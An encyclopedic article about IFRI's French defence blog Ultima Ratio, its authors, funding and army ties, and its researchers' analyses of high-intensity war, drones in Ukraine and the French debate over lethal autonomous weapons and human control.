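# Ultima Ratio, IFRI's French defence blog, and its treatment of autonomous weapons

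## What Ultima Ratio is, who writes it and who funds the institute behind it

Ultima Ratio is a French defence blog. It belongs to the Security Studies Center (Centre des études de sécurité), the defence research team at the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), a Paris think tank that Thierry de Montbrial founded in 1979. The name is Latin for "last argument" and is short for *ultima ratio regum*, "the last argument of kings", a motto that Louis XIV put on his cannon. The motto means that rulers turn to force when everything else has failed.

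IFRI's Security Studies Center dates from the 1990s and studies how armies fight, what they buy and how governments use them. Autonomous weapons fall under armament and defence technology, one of its four current research areas. IFRI's page for the Center lists drones and artificial intelligence among the technologies that "pose new operational and ethical challenges for combatants".

### The blog and its neighbours

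Ultima Ratio's launch date is uncertain, but the blog began, or at least IFRI began advertising it, around 2010 or 2011. IFRI's annual report for 2010, *Rapport d’activité 2010* (2010), has a full page on the institute's dealings with the media that doesn't mention a blog. By July 2011 at least one researcher was posting on Ultima Ratio, and the *Rapport d’activité 2011* (2012) describes it as one of the main defence blogs in France.

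That praise deserves some caution because IFRI gave no readership figures to support it, though it did count its online videos (more than 70) on the same page. A year later, IFRI reprinted the sentence word for word in its *Rapport d’activité 2012* (2012). Elsewhere in that report, it grouped the blog with Twitter and Dailymotion videos as part of the Center's effort to build a strong presence in new media. IFRI seems to have thought of Ultima Ratio as a way to reach people who would not open a research paper.

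Evidence about the blog is sparse after 2012, and it is unclear whether it is still running. Its posts are unavailable, so the best guide to its authors' thinking is the work they published elsewhere under their own names.

IFRI's other publications are easy to mistake for the blog. The Center publishes *Focus stratégique*, a series of long research papers. IFRI as a whole publishes *Politique étrangère*, a quarterly journal, which got its own blog for its 75th anniversary, with interviews, book reviews and pieces from the archive. Some of the same people work on several of these publications. Marc Hecker, for instance, was a researcher at the Center, an editor of *Focus stratégique* and deputy editor of the journal, all at about the same time. Despite this overlap, an article in the journal is not evidence of what Ultima Ratio published.

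### The authors

Corentin Brustlein is the contributor to Ultima Ratio who can be identified with the most certainty. Another French defence blog announced a new paper of his in July 2011, and the author's note in Mon Blog Défense's *Focus stratégique No. 20 bis* (2011) ends with the remark that he "blogs at Ultima Ratio". Brustlein was then a research fellow working on nuclear deterrence, missile defence and the transformation of armed forces. The paper dealt with anti-access, the use of missiles, mines, submarines and similar weapons to keep an intervening force from getting near. Brustlein argued that Western states had built their armies around expeditions abroad for fifteen years, and that this had encouraged the spread of weapons that could make such expeditions no longer worthwhile. He used Iran as his example. By February 2020 he was directing the Center. He was later succeeded by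 Élie Tenenbaum, who had been a research assistant there in 2010 with an interest in guerrilla war and military doctrine.

It is less clear who wrote for the blog besides Brustlein, because IFRI credited it to the Center without naming contributors. The Center's staff list suggests who they might have been. In 2012 it had eight names, including three army officers on secondment: Lieutenant-Colonel Guillaume Garnier and two officers of major's rank, Michel Baud and Benoît Michel. The five civilians were Brustlein, Hecker, Tenenbaum, Aline Leboeuf, who worked on African conflicts and post-war reconstruction, and the director at the time, Étienne de Durand. The share of officers among those who posted could have been higher or lower than the three in eight on the staff list.

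The officers also came and went. Anne-Henry Budan de Russé left in July 2010, Michel arrived that September, and Pierre Chareyron, a lieutenant-colonel on the team in 2010, was no longer listed by the end of 2011. Such officers write in public for a short time and then usually return to an army that decides on their promotions, which may make some of them careful. Their military service also means that they know how units and equipment behave in the field, which many civilian analysts have to take on trust. IFRI still bases the Center's credibility on its "civil-military team".

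### Other French defence blogs

There were already enough French-language strategic blogs to attract study when Ultima Ratio joined them. François Mabille's *Blogosphère stratégique francophone* examined them in November 2010. Journalists ran some of the best-known ones, such as Jean-Dominique Merchet's *Secret Défense*. The circles overlapped, and in 2012 the Center held a series of lunchtime seminars on French defence with *Secret Défense* and the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS), another Paris think tank. Serving soldiers blogged much less. A 2014 count found seven active blogs by them, which is not surprising given their legal duty of reserve when they speak in public. Hecker, from the Center, and the political scientist Thomas Rid published a study of how the military uses the internet. In October 2012, Hecker and his colleague Baud gave IFRI's corporate members a lunch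 talk on armies and the web. Platforms such as *Le Rubicon*, which publish edited articles from many outside contributors, came later. Ultima Ratio shared features with both journalists' and soldiers' blogs, since it carried an institution's name and its team included serving military personnel.

### Who pays

IFRI is now a foundation "recognized as being of public utility", a French legal status for private bodies that serve a public purpose. It says it relies largely on private donors, both companies and individuals. In 2010 it had about €6.7 million in funding, some 70% of it from private sources, and 92 partner companies. For 2011, IFRI said companies alone provided more than 70% of its funding. It reported more than 70 partner companies and organisations for 2024 and over 90 for 2026.

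A company can join IFRI as a member, pay for the work of a particular research team, or do both as a "major partner". French law treats all three as patronage and gives the donor a tax break. Members also get private dinners and talks, which in 2011 included one with the defence minister, Gérard Longuet, and one with Louis Gallois, who ran the aerospace group EADS (now Airbus).

Arms makers were among the donors in the early 2010s. The 2012 partner list has about seventy names, including EADS, its defence arm Cassidian, the engine and military electronics maker Safran, and COGES, the company that runs the Eurosatory arms fair outside Paris. In 2010 IFRI listed EADS as a major partner and the group's defence arm as a backer of research programmes. Most of the other partners on the 2012 list, such as L'Oréal, Sodexo and many banks, have little to do with weapons. Thales and Dassault, two French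 firms that one might expect to find, are missing. The lists give no sums, so they do not show how much of the Center's budget came from the arms industry. IFRI's page on the Center gives the number of partners for 2026 but does not name them.

De Montbrial answers these worries by saying that IFRI's independence rests on its legal status, the variety of its backers and a habit of free inquiry that its staff have built up. Variety is a reasonable safeguard against capture by a single company, since an institute with ninety donors can risk annoying one of them. It is a weaker safeguard against a leaning that many donors share. Large French companies that sell abroad and the ministries they deal with probably agree on quite a lot, including that France should have strong armed forces and an industry able to equip them.

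### Ties to the armed forces

IFRI's links with the state matter at least as much as its corporate money. The Center includes a Defence Research Unit (Laboratoire de recherche sur la défense), which IFRI described in 2012 as a "joint venture" between itself and the army staff. The unit's stated aim was to propose and promote ways to transform and strengthen French defence. In the same passage, IFRI described the unit's work as free of any institutional affiliation, which is hard to fully reconcile with a joint venture with the army staff. IFRI has also said the unit studies French forces first.

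The Center also published its *Proliferation Papers*, a series on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, with the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, the public body that designs France's nuclear warheads. Brustlein was the series' deputy editor. In June 2012 the Center's researchers spoke at Eurosatory, where Brustlein sat on a panel about the strategic environment and the equipment it calls for. IFRI has also held a research contract on future conflicts jointly with the FRS, and the staffs of the army, navy and air force steered that work.

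These ties help explain which questions the blog's writers ask about autonomous weapons. A unit that the army staff helps to run will ask how France should fight and with what. It is much less likely to ask whether France should give up a class of weapon altogether, so readers who want the case for doing so will have to look elsewhere for at least part of it.

They are a much weaker guide to the answers. In November 2010, while still on secondment at the Center, Chareyron published an article in the review *Études* under the title "Ces guerres qu'on ne sait plus gagner" (the wars we no longer know how to win), which is unflattering to the armed forces. The same year, while French troops were still in Afghanistan, *Focus stratégique* published a paper on whether civilian aid there was a costly illusion. By contrast, a 2012 paper in the series placed French defence budgets "between denial and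 decline", a view that any arms company would have welcomed but that may also have been right. A donor's interest in a conclusion is a good reason to check the argument more closely, particularly where the author recommends buying something the donor makes, but the argument still has to be judged on its merits.

### Four terms

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. One example is a munition that circles over an area until its sensor picks up a certain type of radar, and then dives on it. A cruise missile that flies itself to coordinates chosen by an officer does not qualify, because the officer selected the target. French writers use the abbreviation SALA for lethal autonomous weapons.

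A partly autonomous weapon, SALIA in French, is a lethal weapon that has some autonomous functions but stays under human command. It might steer itself, keep a camera on a moving vehicle or suggest targets for an operator to choose from. The same drone could count as partly or fully autonomous, depending on how its crew has set the software and whether anyone has to approve the attack.

Human control is the requirement that a person understands, decides on and can answer for a use of force. Someone who approves every target the software proposes, without knowing why it picked them, has decided only in a very weak sense, and a court might struggle to hold that person to account. People who accept the requirement disagree about when the decision must be made. Some want a human choice before each strike, while others think it is enough for a commander to set the area, time and kind of target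 in advance.

High-intensity warfare is large-scale combat between well-armed forces that lose people and equipment and use up ammunition at a high rate. A long campaign against insurgents can be bloody and politically decisive without meeting this definition. Much of the Center's work around 2010 dealt with such campaigns, in papers on Afghanistan, counterinsurgency and nation-building in Timor. French politicians were turning to high-intensity warfare before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Rapport d’information sur la préparation à la haute intensité* (Mirallès and Thiériot, 2022) examined how ready France was for it, and the National Assembly registered the report on 17 February, one week before the invasion.

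## How its authors see high-intensity war and new technology

Rémy Hémez, an army major, was running Ultima Ratio in June 2016, when Lieutenant-Colonel Arnaud Planiol interviewed him for a study ordered by the defence ministry's communications office. Planiol (2017), in *Les Blogs de défense en France*, named Ultima Ratio as one of the few French defence blogs with more than one author, so it was still active four years after the annual report that praised it. He also found that discussion was moving from blogs to Twitter.

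Under his own name, Hémez published a *Focus stratégique* paper in March 2017 on how forces survive on the battlefield, and a book in 2023 on military deception. The subjects are closely related, since soldiers survive largely by not being found. Élie Tenenbaum, the Center's director, cited both works when he wrote about high-intensity warfare.

### High intensity without total war

By 2022 French soldiers, politicians and journalists were talking about high intensity without agreeing on what it meant. The army had defined it in 2020 as a sustained clash between large manoeuvre forces. In *La haute intensité*, an article for *Le Rubicon*, Jeangène Vilmer (2022) examined the limits of the concept and its implications for France.

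A year later Tenenbaum (2023), in *Haute intensité*, a paper for the Center, tried to pin the term down. He started from a formula by two researchers, Thierry and Éloïse Berthier:

I = E / (V × T)

I is the intensity of a fight and E is the kinetic energy that enters the battlefield, in anything from a shell to a warship. V is the volume of the battlefield and T is how long the fighting lasts. A lot of fire in a small space over a short time therefore gives a high intensity. Tenenbaum added two things to the formula: how advanced the equipment is for its age, and how many people it kills. He called the combination "high capability intensity", which a Roman legion had in its day but would not have now.

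The formula is more useful as an illustration than for calculation. Tenenbaum himself raised the problem that armies spread out as weapons become deadlier, a pattern the American historian Trevor Dupuy had documented. Spreading out increases V and so lowers I, even though the weapons are deadlier.

More usefully, Tenenbaum separated capability from political stakes. Jihadist groups in the Sahel fight for everything they have, but with very modest means. The United States sent 300,000 troops, armoured divisions and strategic bombers to Korea but never mobilised its whole economy. In the short Falklands War of 1982, British forces had to use their most advanced weapons, though neither Britain's nor Argentina's survival was at stake.

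A common objection in France to preparing for major war is that nuclear weapons already prevent it. Tenenbaum accepted that they probably rule out an attack on the country's vital interests, but he listed several wars they might not prevent. Russia could attack a NATO ally. Greece, the United Arab Emirates or Djibouti could call on France under a defence agreement. A group like Hezbollah, armed by a larger power, could fight French troops. A state could seize a French overseas territory, believing that Paris would not use nuclear weapons over it. If French conventional forces were too weak for such a war, the president would have to choose between nuclear escalation and giving way.

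It is a good argument against relying on deterrence alone. But Tenenbaum gave no probabilities for these wars, and the argument doesn't show how much France should spend on preparing for each.

### What French forces lack

Tenenbaum writes that the largest land force France planned to send to a major war shrank from three divisions (50,000 soldiers) in 1994 to two (30,000) in 2008 and one (15,000) in 2013. Russia and Ukraine each had about 300,000 fighters along the front when he was writing. The military programming law for 2024–2030 also cut the number of combat aircraft planned for such a war from 45 to 40, and the number of large drone systems from four to two.

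He called forces of this kind "bonsai armies" because they have only a little of everything. Ukraine lost more than 200 tanks in the first month of the invasion, as many as France's entire Leclerc fleet. Its small quadcopter drones lasted about four flights each. Its gunners fired some 150,000 shells a month, which by Tenenbaum's account was far more than European industry produced in a year. France, meanwhile, was buying missiles in very small numbers and sending frigates to sea with too few weapons.

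Tenenbaum wanted France to have some extra volume, better protection against being found and hit, and more repair crews and medics, but he did not want it to copy Ukraine's numbers. He warned that nuclear weapons and NATO membership put France in a different position, and he thought ageing European societies could not build mass armies anyway. He also wanted reinvestment in control of the air, especially in ways to destroy or jam enemy air defences, which French forces lacked. Without that control, he argued, the ground war comes to look like the First World War. His priorities for the army were artillery and drones, because aircraft would be too busy fighting for control of the air to support troops as they used to.

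### Seeing the battlefield

Drones and satellites have made it very hard to hide near the front in Ukraine. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a *Focus stratégique* report that Tenenbaum co-wrote, describes several enemy drones watching every kilometre of the front. Soldiers move in twos and threes to avoid being a worthwhile target. In a "kill zone" 20 to 30 kilometres deep, drone crews can spot and attack anything that moves.

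The Center's work gives several reasons to doubt that an army could succeed just by buying enough sensors to see everything. Someone has to interpret what the sensors collect. Ukraine relies on software such as Delta, which combines reports from many sensors on one map, and Kostiuk and colleagues concluded that filtering the information and acting on it quickly mattered more than visibility alone. An army can also see a target and still miss it. They reported that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% during Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

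Cameras also can't show what an enemy is thinking. In *Le retour de la haute intensité en Ukraine*, a study for the Center on the lessons for land forces, Bansept stressed how hard it is to anticipate an adversary's reactions. IFRI had published a paper on tactical surprise in the digital age as early as July 2016, and in 2023 Tenenbaum still counted tricks and concealment among the cheaper ways to survive.

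The French army is far from able to see everything on the battlefield. Tenenbaum reported that in ORION, a recent exercise, headquarters struggled to meet a goal of destroying 30% of the enemy's forces far behind the front. They had too few launchers, the launchers' range was too short, and they had too few sensors to find targets.

### Drones compared with engines

Vincent Tourret, a doctoral student in Montreal who studies Russian strategic culture, makes the boldest claim about drones in the Center's publications. His *Design, Destroy, Dominate* (2025) argues that dronisation probably amounts to a military revolution on the scale of motorisation in the last century.

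Tourret compared drones with the engine in general, not with the tank. Engines changed how armies moved, supplied themselves and treated their wounded, and they needed factories, fuel and mechanics. He saw drones spreading through an army in a similar way. Crews use them to find targets, drop bombs, lay mines, relay radio signals and carry ammunition over the last few hundred metres. The crews rely on workshops that can redesign a drone in days, volunteers who raise money for parts, and soldiers who change the radio or the warhead just before use. Tourret held that a military revolution requires changes in organisation and in ideas about how to win, as well as in equipment, and he thought that Ukraine met these conditions.

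Tourret cites figures on missions from both sides of the war. According to a 2024 Russian publication, first-person-view (FPV) drones flew 40 to 50% of all reconnaissance and combat missions. A pilot steers an FPV drone using live video from its camera, often straight into the target. According to a 2023 Ukrainian estimate, 86% of intelligence and reconnaissance missions used drones of any type. These figures can't show which side relied on drones more, because the first covers only one type of drone and the second only one type of mission. Tourret also gave an estimate that drones caused 60 to 70% of all losses in Ukraine by 2025. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the most drone-heavy conflict before that, they caused about 45% of losses in armoured vehicles, artillery and air defence.

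Tourret put the average life of common reconnaissance drones at about five days. He treated this short life as part of the design, because a cheap drone that its makers keep changing is harder to counter than an expensive one that stays the same for ten years.

He nevertheless told European forces not to rush, since they can watch which solutions work in Ukraine before paying for them. His first recommendation was a shared information system like Delta, because the French army, navy and air force still run largely separate digital networks. He then wanted regiments to experiment with drones and learn to modify them, with help from reservists, competitions and civilian clubs. At this stage he considered such experimentation a higher priority than mass production. He recommended concentrating the most advanced drones on long-range strikes, mainly against air defences and targets behind the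 front. These strikes would use munitions with a range of 50 to 200 kilometres, and a single command or targeting chain would coordinate them with other weapons. In the long run, he wanted these efforts to feed into a European programme for strikes at 1,000 kilometres.

A French arms maker could like much of the last part of that list, but it would be less keen on the advice to hold off on mass production and let soldiers and hobbyists tinker.

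### The eight lessons of 2026

The report by Kostiuk and colleagues is broader and more practical than Tourret's study. Three of its four authors work at Eastern Circles, a French think tank on Eastern Europe. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which plans for the alliance's future wars, supported the work. The report's lessons cover unmanned vehicles, jamming, artificial intelligence, satellites, combat software, defence against drones, the cost of air defence and long-range strikes.

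Most of them recommend many cheap systems that work together over a few excellent ones. Ukraine could not go on firing expensive missiles at cheap drones, so it added mobile gun teams and interceptor drones. At sea it used explosive drone boats, missiles and aerial drones to disable or destroy about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet. Ground robots have done less well. They carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, but they lose their radio link and get stuck in debris, and a unit of thirty soldiers typically has only two or three.

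Kostiuk and colleagues were more cautious about artificial intelligence than some of their language suggests. They found that people still made the decisions to kill, and that software mostly helped to sort data, navigate and keep a drone on course when jamming cut its link in the last stretch of an attack. Such a drone is a partly autonomous weapon, because a person has picked the target. They advised armies to use AI to speed up human work and not to pursue full autonomy. Yet they also wrote that the advantage would go to whoever first used AI, including automated decision-making, on a mass scale. Their finding describes the war up to 2025 and the second claim is a forecast, so they could both be true, but they give armies conflicting guidance on what to buy.

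Elsewhere in IFRI the tone is more worried. In *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, published in *Politique étrangère*, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) warned that humans could quickly lose control of whole areas of military operations. She directs IFRI's centre on the geopolitics of technology, which is separate from the Security Studies Center.

### How well the outlook holds up

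Together, the Center's studies give a fairly coherent way of judging a new weapon. France may have to fight a short and very destructive war that its nuclear weapons do not prevent. The enemy would constantly watch its forces and jam their communications, and France would lose equipment faster than it could replace it. A weapon is therefore worth having if France can tolerate losing it, build more of it quickly, keep it working without a radio link and connect it to its other systems. Waiting for perfect equipment would leave France with too little of it when the war started.

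This is an army's view of the matter, and it includes little about civilians. Tenenbaum's 2023 paper and Tourret's study deal at length with what kills soldiers and destroys vehicles, but neither examines what the weapons do to people who live near the front. Their subject partly explains this, since a 2016 IFRI study of the French intervention in the Central African Republic dealt directly with protecting civilians. Still, someone who learned about drones only from the high-intensity papers would have a poor basis for deciding which ones a state should refuse to use.

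The focus on France and its allies is explicit and does less harm. A paper about what French forces lack has to focus on France, and the advice on drone boats would help any small country with a coast.

A bigger problem is that the later studies rest heavily on one war, in Ukraine, whereas Tenenbaum drew on Korea, the Gulf, Georgia and Nagorno-Karabakh. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026), which he co-wrote for a think tank in The Hague, reports the findings of another visit to Ukraine. Some of the numbers also have thin support. The claim by Kostiuk and colleagues that drones cause 70 to 80% of casualties comes from an interview with one Ukrainian captain, who commands a drone platoon. It may well be right, since it is close to Tourret's estimate, but people who fly drones are not neutral judges of what drones achieve. The range of evidence is growing,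 though. In October 2026 IFRI published a study of how Iran found targets for its missile and drone strikes that spring.

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist who studies land warfare, doubts that there has been a revolution. In a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that armies adapt to new weapons by dispersing, taking cover and finding countermeasures, so the weapons achieve much less in battle than expected. Some of the Center's own evidence supports him. Russia answered Ukraine's first small drones with truck-mounted jammers, and by the end of 2023 soldiers could carry jammers themselves. Ukraine's defences against long-range drones went from ruinously expensive to roughly affordable in three years.

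The Center's authors reply that drones adapt too. In 2024, large numbers of drones appeared that trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. Jamming doesn't affect them, though the cable makes them heavier, slower and harder to fly. Others use cameras and software to finish an attack on their own. Tourret argues that a countermeasure defeats one model of drone but doesn't stop the workshops that produce the next. Drones' share of losses has also grown a great deal since Biddle's essay. Most of the evidence is now against the view that jamming will make drones marginal.

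The comparison with engines is weaker, because motorisation eventually gave armies back the ability to advance quickly, whereas drones in Ukraine have so far helped to take it away. Tourret himself described infantry leaving their armoured vehicles and creeping forward in small groups. He could answer that engines also took decades to reach their potential. But Kostiuk and colleagues argued that drones dominated because neither Russia nor Ukraine could control the air, and they warned against treating small drones as a replacement for air power. If they are right, drones would matter less in a war where NATO aircraft could destroy the enemy's air defences and then attack the drone crews and their workshops. France cannot count on doing this while it lacks the means to suppress enemy air defences.

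## The case for developing autonomous weapons under human command

Armies have a practical reason to want weapons that can operate without a radio link, because drones that depend on one won't last long in the kind of war the Center's authors expect. IFRI published the case for such weapons in its journal, *Politique étrangère*, and in the Center's *Focus stratégique* papers. It is unknown whether anyone also made that case on Ultima Ratio.

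The French army had already shown an interest in autonomous robots. Jeangène Vilmer (2012), in *Robots létaux autonomes*, cited a November 2011 objective in which the army staff foresaw using them by 2035.

### Regulation instead of a ban

Two years later, in *Terminator Ethics*, an article for the journal, Jeangène Vilmer (2014) argued that states should not ban "killer robots". He taught the ethics and law of war at Sciences Po in Paris and, from 2014 to 2016, was part of the French delegation to the Geneva talks on these weapons.

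His first premise was that no weapon works entirely without human intervention. This is true, at least in the sense that somebody has to program the weapon and send it out, but it proves little. Somebody also has to lay a landmine, yet most states have banned anti-personnel mines, partly because nobody chooses their victims.

His second premise was that these weapons raise moral and legal problems similar to those of weapons already in use. If so, it makes more sense to regulate them than to ban them in advance. An English essay with the same title, *Terminator Ethics* (2015), lists the advantages that would be lost under a ban, including lower costs, faster decisions and less dependence on communications.

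The second premise is harder to defend where a machine has to tell civilians from fighters. Jeangène Vilmer replies that soldiers also make mistakes and commit war crimes, so he would require a weapon to respect the law at least as well as people would in the same circumstances. Since 2014 he has also proposed a code of conduct that would keep autonomous weapons away from the hardest decisions. They would attack only objects that are military by nature, such as weapon systems, and not an ambulance that might have lost its legal protection because of how the enemy was using it. They would stay out of cities and work mainly in the air, at sea and underwater. When in doubt, they would hold their fire and consult a human.

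The code greatly strengthens his case because it deals with the situations that worry people most while still allowing a weapon that attacks warships in mid-ocean. Its weak point is the rule about consulting a human. A drone that has lost its radio link can't contact one, so it would have to hold its fire under jamming, which would make it less useful to an army that bought it to overcome jamming.

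### Speed, and the soldier as shepherd

Noël (2018) made a more military argument in *L’Intelligence artificielle révolutionnera-t-elle l’art de la guerre ?*, published in the same journal. He is a former air force officer and was then an associate researcher at the Center's Defence Research Unit.

Noël started from the Pentagon's Maven project, which was already using AI to flag vehicles or people of interest in drone footage because American analysts were getting through only about 15% of their intelligence material. He reasoned that the side with the better AI would understand events sooner and set the pace of operations. That could favour the attacker, contrary to Clausewitz's maxim that defence is the stronger form of war. He expected the largest gains in the air, at sea, in space and in cyberspace, where there are fewer objects to follow and they behave more regularly than people on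 the ground.

Noël's main evidence was a series of simulated air battles in October 2015, in which a program called ALPHA beat an experienced former fighter pilot every time. It responded 250 times faster than the pilot. Noël acknowledged that nobody had yet shown such superiority outside a simulator, where the program presumably had cleaner information than a real aircraft would get.

He then described a disagreement about how to use this speed. Some strategists want "hyperwar", in which human decision-making practically disappears. Those he called "military humanists" object, for instance because they fear losing control of the machines or reject the idea of an algorithm killing people. Noël suggested that soldiers might instead become shepherds of a herd of robots. A soldier could order some of them to watch a large area and authorise them in advance to destroy any hostile vehicle or craft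 that entered it. The robots could give a warning before firing, or not report at all if the soldier preferred not to be distracted.

Noël wrote that this would keep a human place inside the loop of decision and action. That is a loose use of "in the loop", which normally means that a person approves each attack. A shepherd who has switched off the warnings may not know that an attack is happening. Noël also thought that success in combat might decide which model won, so the humanists' model could be rejected even if no one had refuted their arguments.

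But he also recalled Machiavelli's complaint that Italian cities forgot how to fight once they relied on mercenaries, and he feared that citizens who left their defence to algorithms would forget too.

Raphaël Briant's *Focus stratégique* paper of September 2021 dealt with cooperation between humans and machines in air operations. The Center later drew on it, among other sources, for an account of the Future Air Combat System (SCAF), a European project to combine a crewed fighter, accompanying drones and a network linking them. According to that account, software would take over routine work such as flying, managing fuel and dodging missiles, so that the crew could concentrate on commanding the drones and choosing targets.

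### *Deus ex machina*

The Security Studies Center's fullest study of the subject is *Deus ex machina* (de Rochegonde, 2022), *Focus stratégique* No. 110. She wrote it under the research contract that the armed forces steer. In a 2026 article, published under the name de Roucy-Rochegonde, she worries more about losing control.

She defined autonomy in robotics as the ability to decide how and when to do a task, without human supervision, in a changing environment. A machine that drives from one point to another is automated. It becomes autonomous when it can get round an unexpected obstacle and find its way again. She set a much higher bar for weapons, calling one autonomous only if people were completely "out of the loop", with no way to supervise it or step in. This stricter definition let her say that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and would not in the near future, even though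 plenty of machines meet the general one.

The first gains she lists are political. Western publics have become less willing to accept casualties, armies have shrunk, and robots can go where commanders would hesitate to send soldiers. Robots could also give France some of the numbers it lacks. She was more sceptical of claims that they are cheap, because trials had shown that maintenance was expensive, but she expected large savings on training. In battle, software can react to a swarm of drones or a very fast missile when a person has no time to decide. It can also let a weapon finish its mission after jamming has cut the link to its operator.

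De Rochegonde took the risks seriously. Hackers can break into a weapon that runs on software. An enemy can corrupt the data it relies on or fool its sensors, and she noted that a sticker is sometimes enough to defeat facial recognition. Soldiers may distrust a system whose reasoning they can't follow, or trust it too much. Operators who lose their skills may be unable to take over when it fails. She also described a "cliff effect", in which a slight change in the situation suddenly makes a system perform much worse. This risk deserves more weight than she gave it, because a competent enemy will look for changes that trigger it.

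In 2022 she wrote that image recognition based on deep learning was not reliable enough for use in weapons. That judgement is now dated, because software has since helped drones in Ukraine stay on target in the last stretch of an attack, as Kostiuk and colleagues reported.

De Rochegonde described an arms race led by the United States and China, with Russia close behind. The Pentagon spent $4 billion on research into autonomous weapons by 2010 and another $18 billion by 2020. Its 2012 directive allowed fully autonomous weapons if a senior official approved them. China supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing or producing them. Russia relied on testing its robots in war. It sent the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, to Syria, where it reportedly struggled to operate more than 500 metres from its operator, despite a supposed radio range of 3 kilometres. She thought the manufacturers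 might respond by making it more autonomous instead of improving the radio.

She also warned that governments announce such projects partly for prestige, and cited an estimate that fewer than one in five land systems enters service. So the race was less advanced than the announcements suggested, and France had more time than her call for the fastest possible adoption implied.

She mentioned the campaigns for a moratorium but did not support one. She wanted France to refuse fully autonomous weapons, back a political declaration on them, and become the best "fast follower" in adding autonomous functions to its other weapons. The study's title refers to the *deus ex machina*, a god in ancient theatre who arrived by crane to solve everything. Her main reservation was that autonomy would not do that for the French forces.

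### What France told its parliament

French policy takes the same approach. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in April 2019 that Terminator would not march down the Champs-Élysées on 14 July. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2020) gives the reasoning in more detail. It records a July 2020 session at which two members of parliament, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde, presented their report on lethal autonomous weapons. They supported the government's position, though they did not speak for the government.

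They defined a SALA as a weapon that can choose and attack a target alone, in a changing environment, and that people can regain control of only by physically destroying it. They rejected it mainly on military grounds. A commander must be able to give new orders and cancel old ones, and is responsible for the order to fire, so a weapon that makes that decision alone breaks the chain of command. They added that nobody can fully reconstruct how some AI systems reach a decision, that biased training data can cause errors, and that many people see a machine's decision to kill as an affront to human dignity.

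De Ganay and Gouttefarde nevertheless wanted France to continue researching autonomy. A machine reacts in milliseconds and doesn't get tired. They argued that a defence that waits for a human decision may be too late against swarms or very fast missiles. They also feared that Europe would fall behind, and another member quoted them as saying that if the European Union alone accepted a moratorium, it could never catch up. Olivier Becht, a member of the committee, said that more autonomous weapons were certainly not desirable but were unavoidable, since anyone who did without them would lose the fight.

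In April 2021, de Rochegonde reports, the armed forces ministry's Defence Ethics Committee made the distinction explicit by rejecting SALA and supporting the development of SALIA, the partly autonomous kind. SALIA may take over firing only within strict limits on place, time and type of target, and they remain subject to orders and counter-orders. All of these statements date from 2019 to 2021, so French policy in 2026 may differ in some details.

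### A drone that loses its link

The distinction is easiest to see when jamming cuts the human's contact with the weapon. Suppose a French unit sends an armed drone to attack air defence vehicles behind the front. Long before the mission, engineers chose the images used to train its software to recognise those vehicles, and lawyers reviewed the weapon. On the day, a commander decides that the vehicles are lawful targets, marks an area of ten kilometres by ten on the map and allows attacks there for half an hour. The commander also sets the drone to continue, rather than turn back, if it loses its link. An operator then launches it.

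Twelve minutes later, jamming cuts the link before the operator has seen any target. The drone reaches the area, finds two vehicles that match its images and dives at one of them.

People chose the type of target, the area and the half-hour window for the attack, and they accepted the risk of losing contact. The software then selected which vehicle to hit and when. Nobody looked at that vehicle first, so nobody could have noticed an ambulance parked beside it. If the jamming had started a few minutes later, after the operator marked a vehicle on the screen, the software would only have had to keep tracking it, and a person would have chosen the target.

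Under the Ethics Committee's approach, the drone is a SALIA even in the harder case. The committee defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules for using lethal force, beyond the limits people first set. This drone stayed within its assigned area, half-hour window and list of targets. French officers whom de Rochegonde interviewed described much the same arrangement, in which commanders approve a group of targets and the weapon may choose among them.

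By the ordinary definition, however, it is an autonomous weapon, because it selected and attacked a target without further human intervention. It also comes uncomfortably close to the two members of parliament's definition, because from the twelfth minute nobody could have regained control except by shooting it down or ending the jamming. Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy, has a six-level scale on which the second-highest level is a weapon that fires on its own but that an operator can switch off, and the highest is one that nobody can switch off. Jamming can move a drone from the second-highest level to the highest in mid-flight.

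At the Assemblée nationale session, Gouttefarde came close to conceding that the drones in SCAF might have to become fully autonomous. A colleague had raised the possibility because an enemy could jam or hack their links. Gouttefarde replied that these drones were the nearest thing to autonomous weapons, since avoiding interception meant reducing the link or even cutting it. He also described the Spice 250, an Israeli glide bomb that compares what its sensors detect with a library of about 300 targets. If it loses its main target, it can steer itself to a secondary one. Experts he and de Ganay consulted disagreed on whether this counted as artificial intelligence.

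### Does the distinction rule anything out?

The main objection to the French position is that it permits nearly everything armies want, because its ban covers only a weapon nobody wants. Supporters of the policy provide some of the best evidence for this. Gouttefarde said that a weapon that sets its own rules was unlikely ever to exist, partly because it could turn on its makers. De Rochegonde wrote openly that setting SALA apart as the weapons to reject lets France get round ethical obstacles and join the technological race. She thought it unlikely that anyone would build SALA by 2040, although elsewhere in the same study she wrote that they could soon reach the battlefield.

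The range of permitted weapons is very wide. De Rochegonde suggested that France's future tank might travel with fully automated gun turrets that would kill any intruder within a safety radius. The turrets could not rewrite their own rules, but that would make little difference to anyone who entered the radius. De Rochegonde added that using them would require very good knowledge of the surroundings, to avoid hitting civilians or soldiers who could no longer fight.

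Defenders of the distinction can reply that being allowed to develop a weapon doesn't mean being allowed to use it anywhere. The law of war still applies, and the ministry's lawyers review each new weapon throughout its design and development. A commander who sends a drone that can't recognise civilians into a crowded town is responsible for that decision, however France classifies the drone. Defenders also argue that a stricter rule would bind France but not its enemies. De Rochegonde imagined a cornered or outnumbered state using fully autonomous weapons much as armies use minefields, and the Ethics Committee wanted partly autonomous weapons to respond to such an opponent.

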